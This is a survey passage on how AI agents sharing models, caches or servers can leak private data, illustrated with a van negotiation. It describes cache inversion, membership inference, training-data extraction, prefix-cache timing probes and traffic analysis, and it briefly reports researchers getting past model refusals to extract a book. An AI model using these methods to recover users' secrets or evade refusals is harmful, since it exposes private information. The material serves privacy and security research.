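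An agent that receives another agent's cache can continue from it as if it had read the text itself. *KVMARK* (2026) notes that the cache has the right dimensions if both models share an architecture. The models generally also need the same weights for the numbers in the cache to mean the same thing. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, a system in which agents collaborate by exchanging such internal values, without extra training.

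Passing a cache saves time because the first agent doesn't have to write out its findings one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to merge one model's cache into another's. With one pair of small models, a question took 1.6 seconds when the first model wrote an analysis for the second, and less than half a second when it passed its cache. Average accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than with text. Both models had read the same question, so the cache revealed no private information.

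In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave agents different pieces of evidence, a setup closer to the van sale. A coordinator running on Qwen3-4B answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right when it received the agents' caches and 15 when it received their text. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question, and each came with a short readable message. A checker that read only the messages missed tampering with the caches. Brito and Baquero did not measure privacy, but a checker that looked for the buyer's limit only in her agent's messages would also miss it if it leaked through the cache.

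### Different prompts give different internal states

Each layer outputs a hidden state for every token, and the next layer computes its keys and values from it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that these states almost certainly determine the text. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which is not true of the calculator's square key. If s and s′ are two prompts, θ is the trained weights, and r is the final hidden state at the last token, the theorem is that with probability 1

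s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The model must be a decoder-only transformer, the standard design in which each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones. It must have a finite vocabulary, a maximum context length and real-analytic components, which means they are smooth in a strong sense. Training must start from continuously distributed random weights and take finitely many steps, as in the similar result from Hu and colleagues for output probabilities. Here, the step sizes must be between 0 and 1.

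The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give them different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training by gradient descent does not change this.

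The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are, so rounding could in principle make two of them equal. A search for such collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, found none in any model tested. Rounding the weights of several models to four bits produced no collisions either.

### Recovering the text one token at a time

The hidden states identify the text, and Nikolaou and colleagues recover it from them with the SipIt algorithm. An observer with the same weights starts at the first position, runs candidate tokens through the model, and compares each resulting state with the one received. The candidate whose state matches is the first token of the text. The observer keeps that token fixed and repeats the search at each later position. A seller who had recovered "Your limit is $" would find the number that follows in the same way, one token at a time.

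SipIt needs at most T · |V| trials to recover a text of T tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the maximum is 960,000 trials, whereas an observer who could only test whole prompts would face about 10¹³⁵ possible texts. SipIt usually needs far fewer trials than its maximum because it uses gradients to choose promising candidates. It recovered every token of 100 prompts to GPT-2 Small, an old model, in an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. It also recovered every ten-token test prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits.

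Small errors in the received states do not prevent recovery. If Δ is the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at a position, and e is the error, then SipIt still finds the right token whenever

‖e‖ < Δ / 2

because the true token's state remains the closest. With larger errors, recovery may still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Missing states are a bigger obstacle, because SipIt needs the state at every position of one layer. The last state alone determines the whole text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the text from that state to future work. An agent that passed only its last state would therefore be harder to attack than one that passed a full cache, which has entries for every position.

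How well recovery works in practice also depends on the search method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjusted a vector at each position until GPT-2's hidden state nearly matched the target, then looked for a real token close to that vector. This recovered 67% of ten-token prompts exactly. With more steps and more candidates, it recovered 97.5%, taking about 27 seconds per token. Most failures involved common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly.

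A wrong token also spoils the comparison at every later position, but the mismatch then jumps so sharply that the observer can tell where the mistake happened. SipIt's published code, which checks real tokens throughout the search, made no errors on 100 of these prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token context would take about 11 minutes, though larger models would take longer.

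### How much the same weights matter

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar attack on KV caches. The attack assumes that the observer has the cache itself, unlike timing attacks on shared caches. The observer computes cache entries for candidate tokens and looks for one that is unusually close to the entry received. The test used 1,000 real chatbot prompts. The observer saw one layer of the cache and had first calibrated how close a correct match should be. The table shows how closely the recovered word sequences matched the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

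| Weights the observer has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own (five models) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| The base model of a fine-tuned target | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| A different model (LLaMA-7B against LLaMA-2-7B) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Decoders for text partly transferred from one model to another. With caches, however, an observer who has the wrong model recovers almost nothing, so leakage depends almost entirely on shared weights. Fine-tuning protects caches only partially, and gives very little protection in the first layer.

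An agent that can use a raw cache directly will normally be running a suitable model already, so its owner may not need a copy of the weights. Luo and colleagues loaded caches into the model and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The replies only partly matched the original text, scoring about 0.4 on the same scale, but the method needed only one request. If the van agents exchanged full caches, the seller could ask his own agent what the buyer's limit was.

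### Caches translated between models

Agents that use different models may still leak information when they exchange caches. Neither agent can read the other's raw cache, so they need a mapper, a program that converts the sender's cache into the one the receiver's model would have computed from the same text. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a prompt an observer who knew only the receiver's model could recover from a converted cache.

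In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so the observer can compute them in advance for the whole vocabulary and look up the nearest match for each cache entry. The researchers tried this on 500 synthetic private records, such as medical intake forms, each with ten fields like name, Social Security number or diagnosis. With their default mapper for Qwen models, the observer recovered 94.6% of the tokens and all ten fields of every record.

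The mappers for Llama models reproduced the first layer less accurately, and the observer recovered 79.4% to 94.1% of the tokens. It recovered names and diagnoses but not most strings of digits. With a mapper like this, an observer might misread the buyer's $9,000, although a price has fewer digits to get wrong than a Social Security number.

Sending only the deeper layers would not prevent leakage, because classifiers trained on public text recovered 51% to 86% of the tokens from deeper layers of the translated Qwen caches.

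Baser and colleagues argue that any useful mapper must leak in this way. The receiver's model works from its own first-layer keys and values, which identify the tokens, so a mapper that reproduces them well enough for the model to understand the text also lets an observer look the tokens up. The argument is strongest for mappers that replace the receiver's whole reading of the text. A system that sent only deeper layers would not have to reproduce the first one, and it would probably leak somewhat less, since recovery rates are lower for deeper layers.

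Translation therefore removes the protection that different weights provided. Someone with only the seller's model could not read the buyer's raw cache, but they could use that model to read the translated version.

### Removing secrets from a cache

A sender could try to remove the secret before passing on the cache. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a transformation to do this. They alternate between training a decoder to reconstruct the secret from the transformed cache and training the transformation to minimise

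L_task − β · L_rec

L_task is the agents' error on their shared task, L_rec is the decoder's error in reconstructing the secret, and β sets the weight given to secrecy. The transformation improves when the agents do better at the task or the decoder does worse.

In a test with four agents running on Qwen3-4B, LCGuard reduced the decoder's success rate from 87% with raw caches to 22%, while task accuracy fell only from 72% to 71%. The helpfulness score fell further, from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise to the caches reduced the decoder's success rate to 33%, but accuracy dropped to 42%. Training the agents to be discreet in what they write left the decoder's success rate at 85%, because the secrets remained in the caches.

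LCGuard gives no guarantee against a decoder better than the ones it was tested on. With β at 0.25, a small decoder succeeded 28.5% of the time and the largest one 36.5%. Raising β to 2 reduced the success rate to under 20% but lowered task accuracy by about 12 points. Some results look doubtful. For Llama-8B, the reported success rates on two benchmarks are identical to three decimal places for every method, which is very unlikely if the researchers measured them separately.

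### Models that compress their context

Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a block of numbers that stays the same size as the context grows. Each new token updates the whole block, so no entry belongs to a particular token. This prevents anyone from looking up tokens one by one, but also from removing a secret by deleting its entries.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, gave Qwen3.5-2B invented personal histories and let an observer see a coarse version of 0.17% of the recurrent state. They trained classifiers on states from 384 invented people's histories and tested them on those from 128 others. In two runs, the classifiers picked a person's private condition from four options 84% and 89% of the time (chance was 25%). They picked a secret word, also from four options, 43% and 34% of the time.

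After 24 turns about public matters, a classifier trained on the earlier states still identified the private condition 42% of the time. It scored 21% on matched conversations in which the researchers had replaced that condition.

The state also reflected things a person had not necessarily stated. Using comments by 300 synthetic authors, the researchers estimated each author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median.

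These classifiers choose among known options or estimate a single attribute, whereas SipIt recovers the exact text. But they used only a tiny part of the state, and an agent that shared its whole state would reveal at least as much. A seller could train a similar classifier on a few plausible price limits if they could run the buyer's model and record its states.

### What the buyer's agent can safely send

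If the van buyer's agent sends a full cache to an agent that runs on the same model, it effectively sends her instructions and her letter about the job. Encrypting the cache in transit would protect it from third parties but not from the seller, whose agent has to decrypt it to use it.

Deleting the cache entries for the line with her limit would not be enough, because the model computed the later entries with that line in its context. Fu, Min and colleagues demonstrated this in their work on Cache-to-Cache. They had a model read worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' entries. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples, so the question's entries still contained information from them.

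Her agent could instead run the model from scratch on a text that leaves out the limit and the letter, and send the resulting cache. The seller would then learn no more from the cache than from the text.

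## Tests for what shared training data reveals

Even if the buyer's agent keeps everything in its context secret, the seller might still learn about the buyer from the model's weights. Suppose that last year she told an AI assistant about her savings and admitted that she usually pays the asking price. If the provider trained its next model on such conversations and the seller's agent runs on that model, he can question his own copy about her as often as he likes. Her agent can't prevent this because he doesn't need to send it any messages.

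He won't find her $9,000 limit, which is newer than the model, but he may find facts that make some limits more plausible than others.

### How private data gets into shared weights

The most common route is probably a provider training on its customers' conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examines the privacy policies of six US developers and finds that all of them appeared to do this by default. Some kept the conversations indefinitely. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps chats and coding sessions for five years if the user allows training on them, and it filters or obscures sensitive data. Business customers are exempt from this policy, as EMARKETER's *AI’s appetite for data tests Anthropic’s user trust* notes. The buyer's exposure may therefore depend on her account type and on a setting she has never checked.

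Companies can also fine-tune a model together. If ten car dealers pool their sales records to train one bargaining model, each dealer gets a copy trained partly on records of the other nine dealers' customers.

Some agents keep learning from use, which shortens the delay. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* that developers often update booking assistants and similar bots on recent conversations. A price a customer mentioned last month could already be in the weights.

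### Testing for a record the observer already has

For membership inference, the observer needs a record to test, such as a copy of a chat. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses, so the simplest test, which Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, classifies a record as training data if its loss is below a threshold. This test can misclassify records that any model can predict easily. For example, "Is the van still available?" will have a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

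*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models to test whether a record was in a target model's training data. The observer trains several imitations of the target on similar data, knowing which records went into each. The observer then trains a classifier to distinguish the imitations' outputs on records they trained on from their outputs on other records, and applies it to the target. On models of retail purchases built with commercial services, the median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

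The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses shadow models to work out what to expect for each individual record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, train some shadow models with the record and some without it. If p is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer for the record, they calculate

φ = log [p / (1 − p)]

for every shadow model, because φ roughly follows a bell curve and p does not. The models that trained on the record give a mean μ_in and a variance σ²_in, and the others give μ_out and σ²_out. The score for the target model is

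Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at the target's own φ. Suppose φ averages 3 with the record and 1 without it, with a variance of 1 in both cases. A target that gives the correct answer a probability of 95% has a φ of 2.94, so Λ is 6.6, which favors membership. For an easy record that averages 3 either way, the same φ gives a Λ of 1 and tells the observer nothing. The loss test would treat the two records alike.

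Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers were wrong to measure an attack's success by its average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy of 50.05%. A useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about each person gets the same score. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that a test wrongly reports as members, and measuring the share of real members the test finds at that rate.

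On one image classifier, the loss test had an average accuracy of about 60%. But it was right only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the strongest evidence of membership. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the loss test found none. LiRA needed 256 shadow models, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

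### Results on language models

Early tests on large language models did little better than guessing. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on the open Pythia models. They measured success mainly by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing. No attack reached 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. The models were trained on an enormous amount of text about once, so a single document left little trace. Text outside the training data also overlapped with text inside it. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia passage from outside the training data also appeared in the training data.

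Some studies had reported much better results, but their non-members were often newer than the training data, so an attack could succeed by recognising recent writing. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues beat the best published attacks on such data with simple classifiers that did not use the model at all.

The attacks may still have been too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data. On one model trained for several passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

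Banaei and colleagues then measured how training on a document once affects a model. They repeated the last stage of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with a small part of the data replaced. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. They used the official model, which had the same training without the insertions, to estimate how probable each document would otherwise have been.

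For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the comparison gave an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the share found to 16.5% overall, with 52% for short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and under 6% for scientific papers. Short chats with an assistant may be more like the posts than the papers.

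False alarms are a serious problem when members, the documents that were in the training data, are rare. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of those flagged at the 3.8% detection rate would be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise reports that LiRA's positive results become much less reliable on well-trained models when members are rare, although its scores remain useful for ranking records in an audit.

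Evidence from several documents adds up, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024). Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 of their pairs to detect the training 80% of the time. Someone with a dozen of the buyer's chats could test them together, but he would also need similar chats that he knew the model had not read. Scientific papers that the researchers had left out of the training also became more probable, apparently because the model had read similar papers. This increase was almost twice the extra increase from inserting a paper. Without similar unread chats for comparison, the seller might conclude that the model had trained on the buyer's chats when it had only trained on those of other van buyers.

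A document is much easier to detect if it appears in the training data more than once. Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of the scientific papers they had inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each. Later training weakened the effect, and documents inserted near the start of the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. However, the further training that turned the model into a chat assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

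Most of these attacks need token probabilities, which the seller may not get from a commercial service. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only text. It measures how closely a model's continuations of a document match the original text. The attack did about as well as some that use the model's internal values, but it was less effective on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

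### Reconstructing data the observer has never seen

The seller can use membership inference to confirm that the model was trained on the buyer's chat, but only if he already has the chat. To learn something new about her, he would have to get the model to produce it.

Model inversion is the older way to test what a model reveals about its training data. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues took a face-recognition model and a person's name, and searched for an image that the model would match to that name with high confidence. The search produced a recognisable face because each of the model's categories was one person. Shokri and colleagues stress that inversion recovers only what is typical of a category. Inverting a category such as "van buyers" would produce a typical buyer, which would not identify anyone.

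The tests also separate what a model reveals about the people in its training data from what it reveals about people in general. If a model has learnt that people starting new jobs pay more for vans, the seller can apply that to this buyer even if her chats were kept out of the training data.

Verbatim extraction tries to recover the training records themselves. In the standard test, researchers give a model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. Researchers often use books because anyone can check the output. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) reconstructed almost all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with a model from the Llama 3 70B family. They had more success with popular books, which probably appear in the training data many times. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from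 open-weight language models* (2025) found that the largest models memorised far more than smaller ones, and that Llama 3 and 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely. Most models had memorised little of the other books.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing such text, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report tests from 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past refusals in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

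Unlike Harry Potter, the buyer's chat probably appears in the training data only once, and the seller doesn't know how it begins. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data for one of their models. Of the top 1,000, 713 were training data, but even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore detect that a record was in the training data and still be unable to recover it in practice.

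Narrow fine-tuning is riskier, as Zhang and colleagues showed with bots that book restaurants and hotels. Before replying, these bots write a structured summary of what the customer wants, which might include a restaurant, a time and a phone number. Developers train them on summaries of past conversations. The researchers gave the bots only the opening words of a summary, had them generate many candidates, and used a form of membership inference to pick those most likely to be from the training data. At best, 67% of the individual values and 26% of the complete summaries were from that data. When the researchers supplied part of a summary, the best results rose to 100% for values and over 70% for complete summaries.

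A single value, such as the name of a popular restaurant, reveals little about anyone. A complete summary is more serious, and the way these bots are trained makes it easier to extract. Each turn of a conversation becomes a separate training example that repeats much of the summary so far, so even one customer's details can appear several times. However, the attack uses token probabilities from the bot that was trained on the customers' conversations, and it would not extract their bookings from an unrelated assistant.

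### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If two agents share a base model and one side fine-tunes its copy in private, the other side can use the base model to see what the fine-tuning changed.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use this comparison to test for individual records. They look only at positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each one, they compare the log-probability of the correct token in the two models. If P is the sum of all the increases since fine-tuning and N is the sum of all the decreases, the score is

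EZ = P / N

Training on a text pushes up the probability of each correct token, and the push is proportional to one minus that token's current probability. Tokens the model already predicts well therefore change little, and most of the evidence that it was trained on the text comes from tokens it had predicted poorly.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on news articles, either by changing all the weights or by training a small add-on (LoRA). The table shows the share of training texts that the score identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

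| Model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These rates are far higher than those for ordinary pretraining, because fine-tuning uses much less data and often repeats it. In the pool of ten dealers, a dealer with both models could use this method to check whether a particular customer's record came from a competitor. LoRA would reduce the risk considerably, though apparently less in larger models.

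An observer who has no record to test can still try to find out what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its base on the same ordinary, unrelated web text and averaged the differences between their internal values at the first five tokens. The differences pointed to words from the fine-tuning material. Adding an amplified difference to the fine-tuned model's internal values made it write text resembling that material.

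An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent largely worked out the specific details for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

Few observers could make this comparison in practice, because it requires the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Anyone can do it if a dealer fine-tunes a published model and publishes the result, but if the dealer keeps the fine-tuned weights private, outsiders can only chat with the agent. With a commercial base model, normally only the provider has both sets of weights.

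The traces also depend on narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing after the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Mixing the fine-tuning material with an equal amount of ordinary text mostly hid its subject, although some models then learnt the material less well. The method recovers information closer to a company's policy than to a customer's secret. For example, it might show that a dealer had trained its agent to push extended warranties, but not what any one buyer had paid.

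### What overlapping data adds

When two companies train separate models on much the same public text, one company can use its own model as a reference to help determine whether the other's model trained on a certain document. The reference model shows roughly what probability a model trained on similar text would assign to the document.

Banaei and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect the training 80% of the time.

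| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the final training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model with the same training data in a different order, without the inserted documents | 0.745 | 14 |
| The official model, identical except for the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |

A reference model with nearly the same training data is almost as good as a perfect one, but real companies' data won't match that closely. Their data can still overlap too much. Duan and colleagues point out that a good reference should lack the documents in question, whereas companies that collect text from the web tend to collect the same pages. If both models trained on the seller's old forum post, comparing them may not show that either did.

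Models can also come to share data when one trains on another's outputs. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small networks to memorise random labels, then trained student networks on the first networks' output probabilities for some of the examples. In a test with three possible labels, the students correctly labelled about 50% of the examples they had never seen, compared with about 30% for students trained on the labels alone. In some other tests, the students recovered every hidden label. These networks were tiny, but the result suggests that a provider could pass on a customer's data by training a new model on an old one's probabilities, even after removing that customer's data from the training text.

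None of these methods reveals the buyer's current context. Even if the seller extracted her old chat from the weights, he would still have to infer the $9,000 from her agent's messages. Overlap between their models' training data would help him do that only to the extent that it made his model respond like hers.

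## Timing and traffic measurements on shared servers

When the van buyer's and seller's agents use the same commercial model, the provider may run them on the same machines. Earlier work for the buyer's agent can then change how quickly those machines respond to the seller. Someone who can watch the buyer's internet connection can also see the size and timing of the data her agent receives, although encryption hides the words. Either signal could reveal something that her agent's messages do not.

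### How a stored prompt speeds up a reply

Before a model can write the first token of a reply, it has to compute a KV cache for its whole context. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an agent's standing instructions, so serving programs use prefix caching: they keep the cache for a while and reuse it for later requests that start identically. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a prompt with a 2,119-token prefix. The first token took 150 milliseconds when the server had to process the prefix and 33 milliseconds when it had already cached it.

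If all customers share one prompt cache, a fast reply shows that somebody has recently sent the same text. The seller could send a request that begins with a guess at the buyer's prompt and measure how long the first token takes. He would learn only whether the server had stored his guess, whereas an agent that received the buyer's cache could recover her prompt. A private copy of the weights would not help him, because he has to query the machines that served her. His own agent can run on any model, as long as he has an account that uses the same shared cache.

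vLLM, an open-source serving program, divides prompts into blocks of 16 tokens and files each block under a key:

keyⱼ = H(keyⱼ₋₁, blockⱼ)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that is practically unique to it. Each key depends on all the earlier blocks, so a probe matches only up to the first block that differs. To match the block containing the buyer's limit, the seller needs every token before the limit and the rest of that block.

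An attacker who knew none of the block's 16 tokens would face about 10⁸³ possibilities, according to Addagada's calculation for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. An attacker who knows the template and lacks only the amount can test each amount with one request, so testing the 31 multiples of $100 from $7,000 to $10,000 would take at most 31 requests.

Each probe stores the attacker's own guess, so he can test an amount only once until the server deletes the entry. Providers say they keep entries for between five minutes and 24 hours (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Where the Savings Go*). A match also doesn't show who sent the text. If hundreds of buyers use the same template, one of them has probably set a limit of $9,000. A prompt that starts with the buyer's name would avoid this confusion, but the attacker would then have to know exactly how the name appears.

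The time difference may also be tiny. A guess with the wrong amount still matches everything before the limit, so a correct guess saves only the processing of the text from there on. If the limit is near the end of the prompt, that text may fill only one block. Sun and Xiao timed probes that matched one block and got an advantage of 0.07, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is certainty.

### Laboratory attacks and audits of live services

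In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early study of this leak, Song, Pang and colleagues guessed prompts one token at a time. They succeeded 89% of the time, using about 113 requests per token, according to a comparison in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). PromptPeek, an attack by Wu and colleagues (2025), used the order of replies. Some servers first answer the request that matches the most stored text, so a correct guess gets a reply before the dummy requests sent with it. PromptPeek recovered whole prompts 95% of the time, using 148 to 306 requests per token.

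These success rates come from tests on open-source serving programs. Addagada notes that newer versions of vLLM no longer allow one-token blocks, which prevents attackers from guessing text token by token, but attackers can still test one amount in a known template.

Gu and colleagues then audited 17 commercial services and found that seven of them shared caches between users. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers responded by sharing caches only within a single account. If the buyer's and seller's agents use separate accounts at such a provider, the seller's probes can't match anything the buyer's agent has cached.

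This protection can fail when a middleman pools its customers' requests. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested the live services of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. One account sent random 4,096-token prompts, and another sent prompts with the same first 95%. All three providers kept the accounts separate when accessed directly. But the marketplace OpenRouter by default forwards its users' requests under its own credentials, so a provider treats them all as one customer.

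Fahey found cache sharing between OpenRouter users at all three providers. On Fireworks, matching prompts got their first token in 386 milliseconds on average, compared with 428 for others. Measuring timing was unnecessary on Groq because its replies included the number of tokens taken from the cache. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the probes matched. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report, but the paper doesn't mention a fix.

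A marketplace that supplied agents to both the van's buyer and its seller under one account would create the same problem. The seller could register as a second buyer, enter a limit of $9,000 and time the agent's first reply. This could work only if the seller could reproduce everything in the first buyer's prompt up to and including the limit.

### Timing the requests behind a probe

A provider could keep sharing caches but delay the replies that come too quickly. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao showed in a laboratory that this isn't enough, because a cache match also speeds up every request waiting behind the probe. When a probe matched 1,024 stored tokens, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier.

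One attack places the observer's own short requests before and after the probe and counts the processing steps the server takes to finish them. In tests that replayed recorded traffic from a real service at up to half of one server's capacity, a single probe detected stored texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. On an idle server, a version of the attack could detect a single stored block.

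In another test, the victim's program answered questions by looking up passages from Wikipedia. The observer knew when the program received a question and had four candidate passages to choose from. The observer identified the passage the program had retrieved first in 85% to 97% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao found no sign that the timing of other requests reveals a prompt's length on large live services. They sent either a very long or a short prompt to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and timed other requests sent around it. The long prompt clearly delayed its own reply, but timing the requests sent just after it gave an advantage of at most 0.04 in guessing whether the prompt was long or short, which was within measurement noise. A large service probably spreads its load over too many machines for one request to affect another noticeably. The tests used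 one model from each company, so they don't rule out the attack on smaller services.

### Packet sizes and rhythm

Only someone who can observe the buyer's network traffic, such as her internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can carry out a traffic attack. The usual encryption hides the content of a message but adds only a fixed number of bytes to its length. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how Weiss and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct plausible replies from a series of these lengths.

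McDonald and Bar Or tested whether packet sizes and arrival times also reveal the subject of a prompt. They recorded encrypted replies from 28 models on live services. Some replies answered 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and the rest answered 11,716 unrelated questions. They scored classifiers on finding the money-laundering conversations without false alarms, with 100% as a perfect score. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

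The researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For the same number of models, they estimated that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This estimate is weaker than it seems because their figures imply a test set of only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 could easily raise no false alarms in a set that small, yet at that rate the observer would get about 50 false alarms for every money-laundering conversation found.

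Speculative decoding creates another signal. To save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The main model accepts more of the draft when the text is predictable, so the speed of a reply and the number of tokens in each packet depend on the content. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an observer could identify prompts from this pattern with more than 50% accuracy, even when padding made all tokens the same length. Carlini and Nasr demonstrated timing attacks on such optimisations in GPT-4 and Claude the same year.

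After McDonald and Bar Or reported their results, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to streamed replies, as Cloudflare had done after the earlier attack. On GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though grouping tokens worked better on most other models tested. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the known attack impractical.

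Grouping tokens into packets still leaks some information. *NetEcho* (2025) describes how steady intervals between packets can help an observer estimate how many tokens each contains. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that timing still varies with the type of prompt and that different models produce different traffic patterns. Someone watching the buyer's connection might therefore learn which model her agent uses, which a seller needs to know first to simulate it.

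Her limit would be much harder to get this way, because "$8,500" and "$9,000" have the same number of characters and her agent should not be writing the limit in its replies. Training a classifier requires traffic from the same model and service, but any customer can generate that traffic, so an observer gains little from having an agent that shares her model.

### Separate caches and their cost

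A provider can separate customers by adding a secret value (a salt) to the first block's key. Every later key depends on the first, so customers with different salts get different keys even when they send identical text, and the seller's probes never match the buyer's blocks. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request, so a marketplace could supply a different one for each user.

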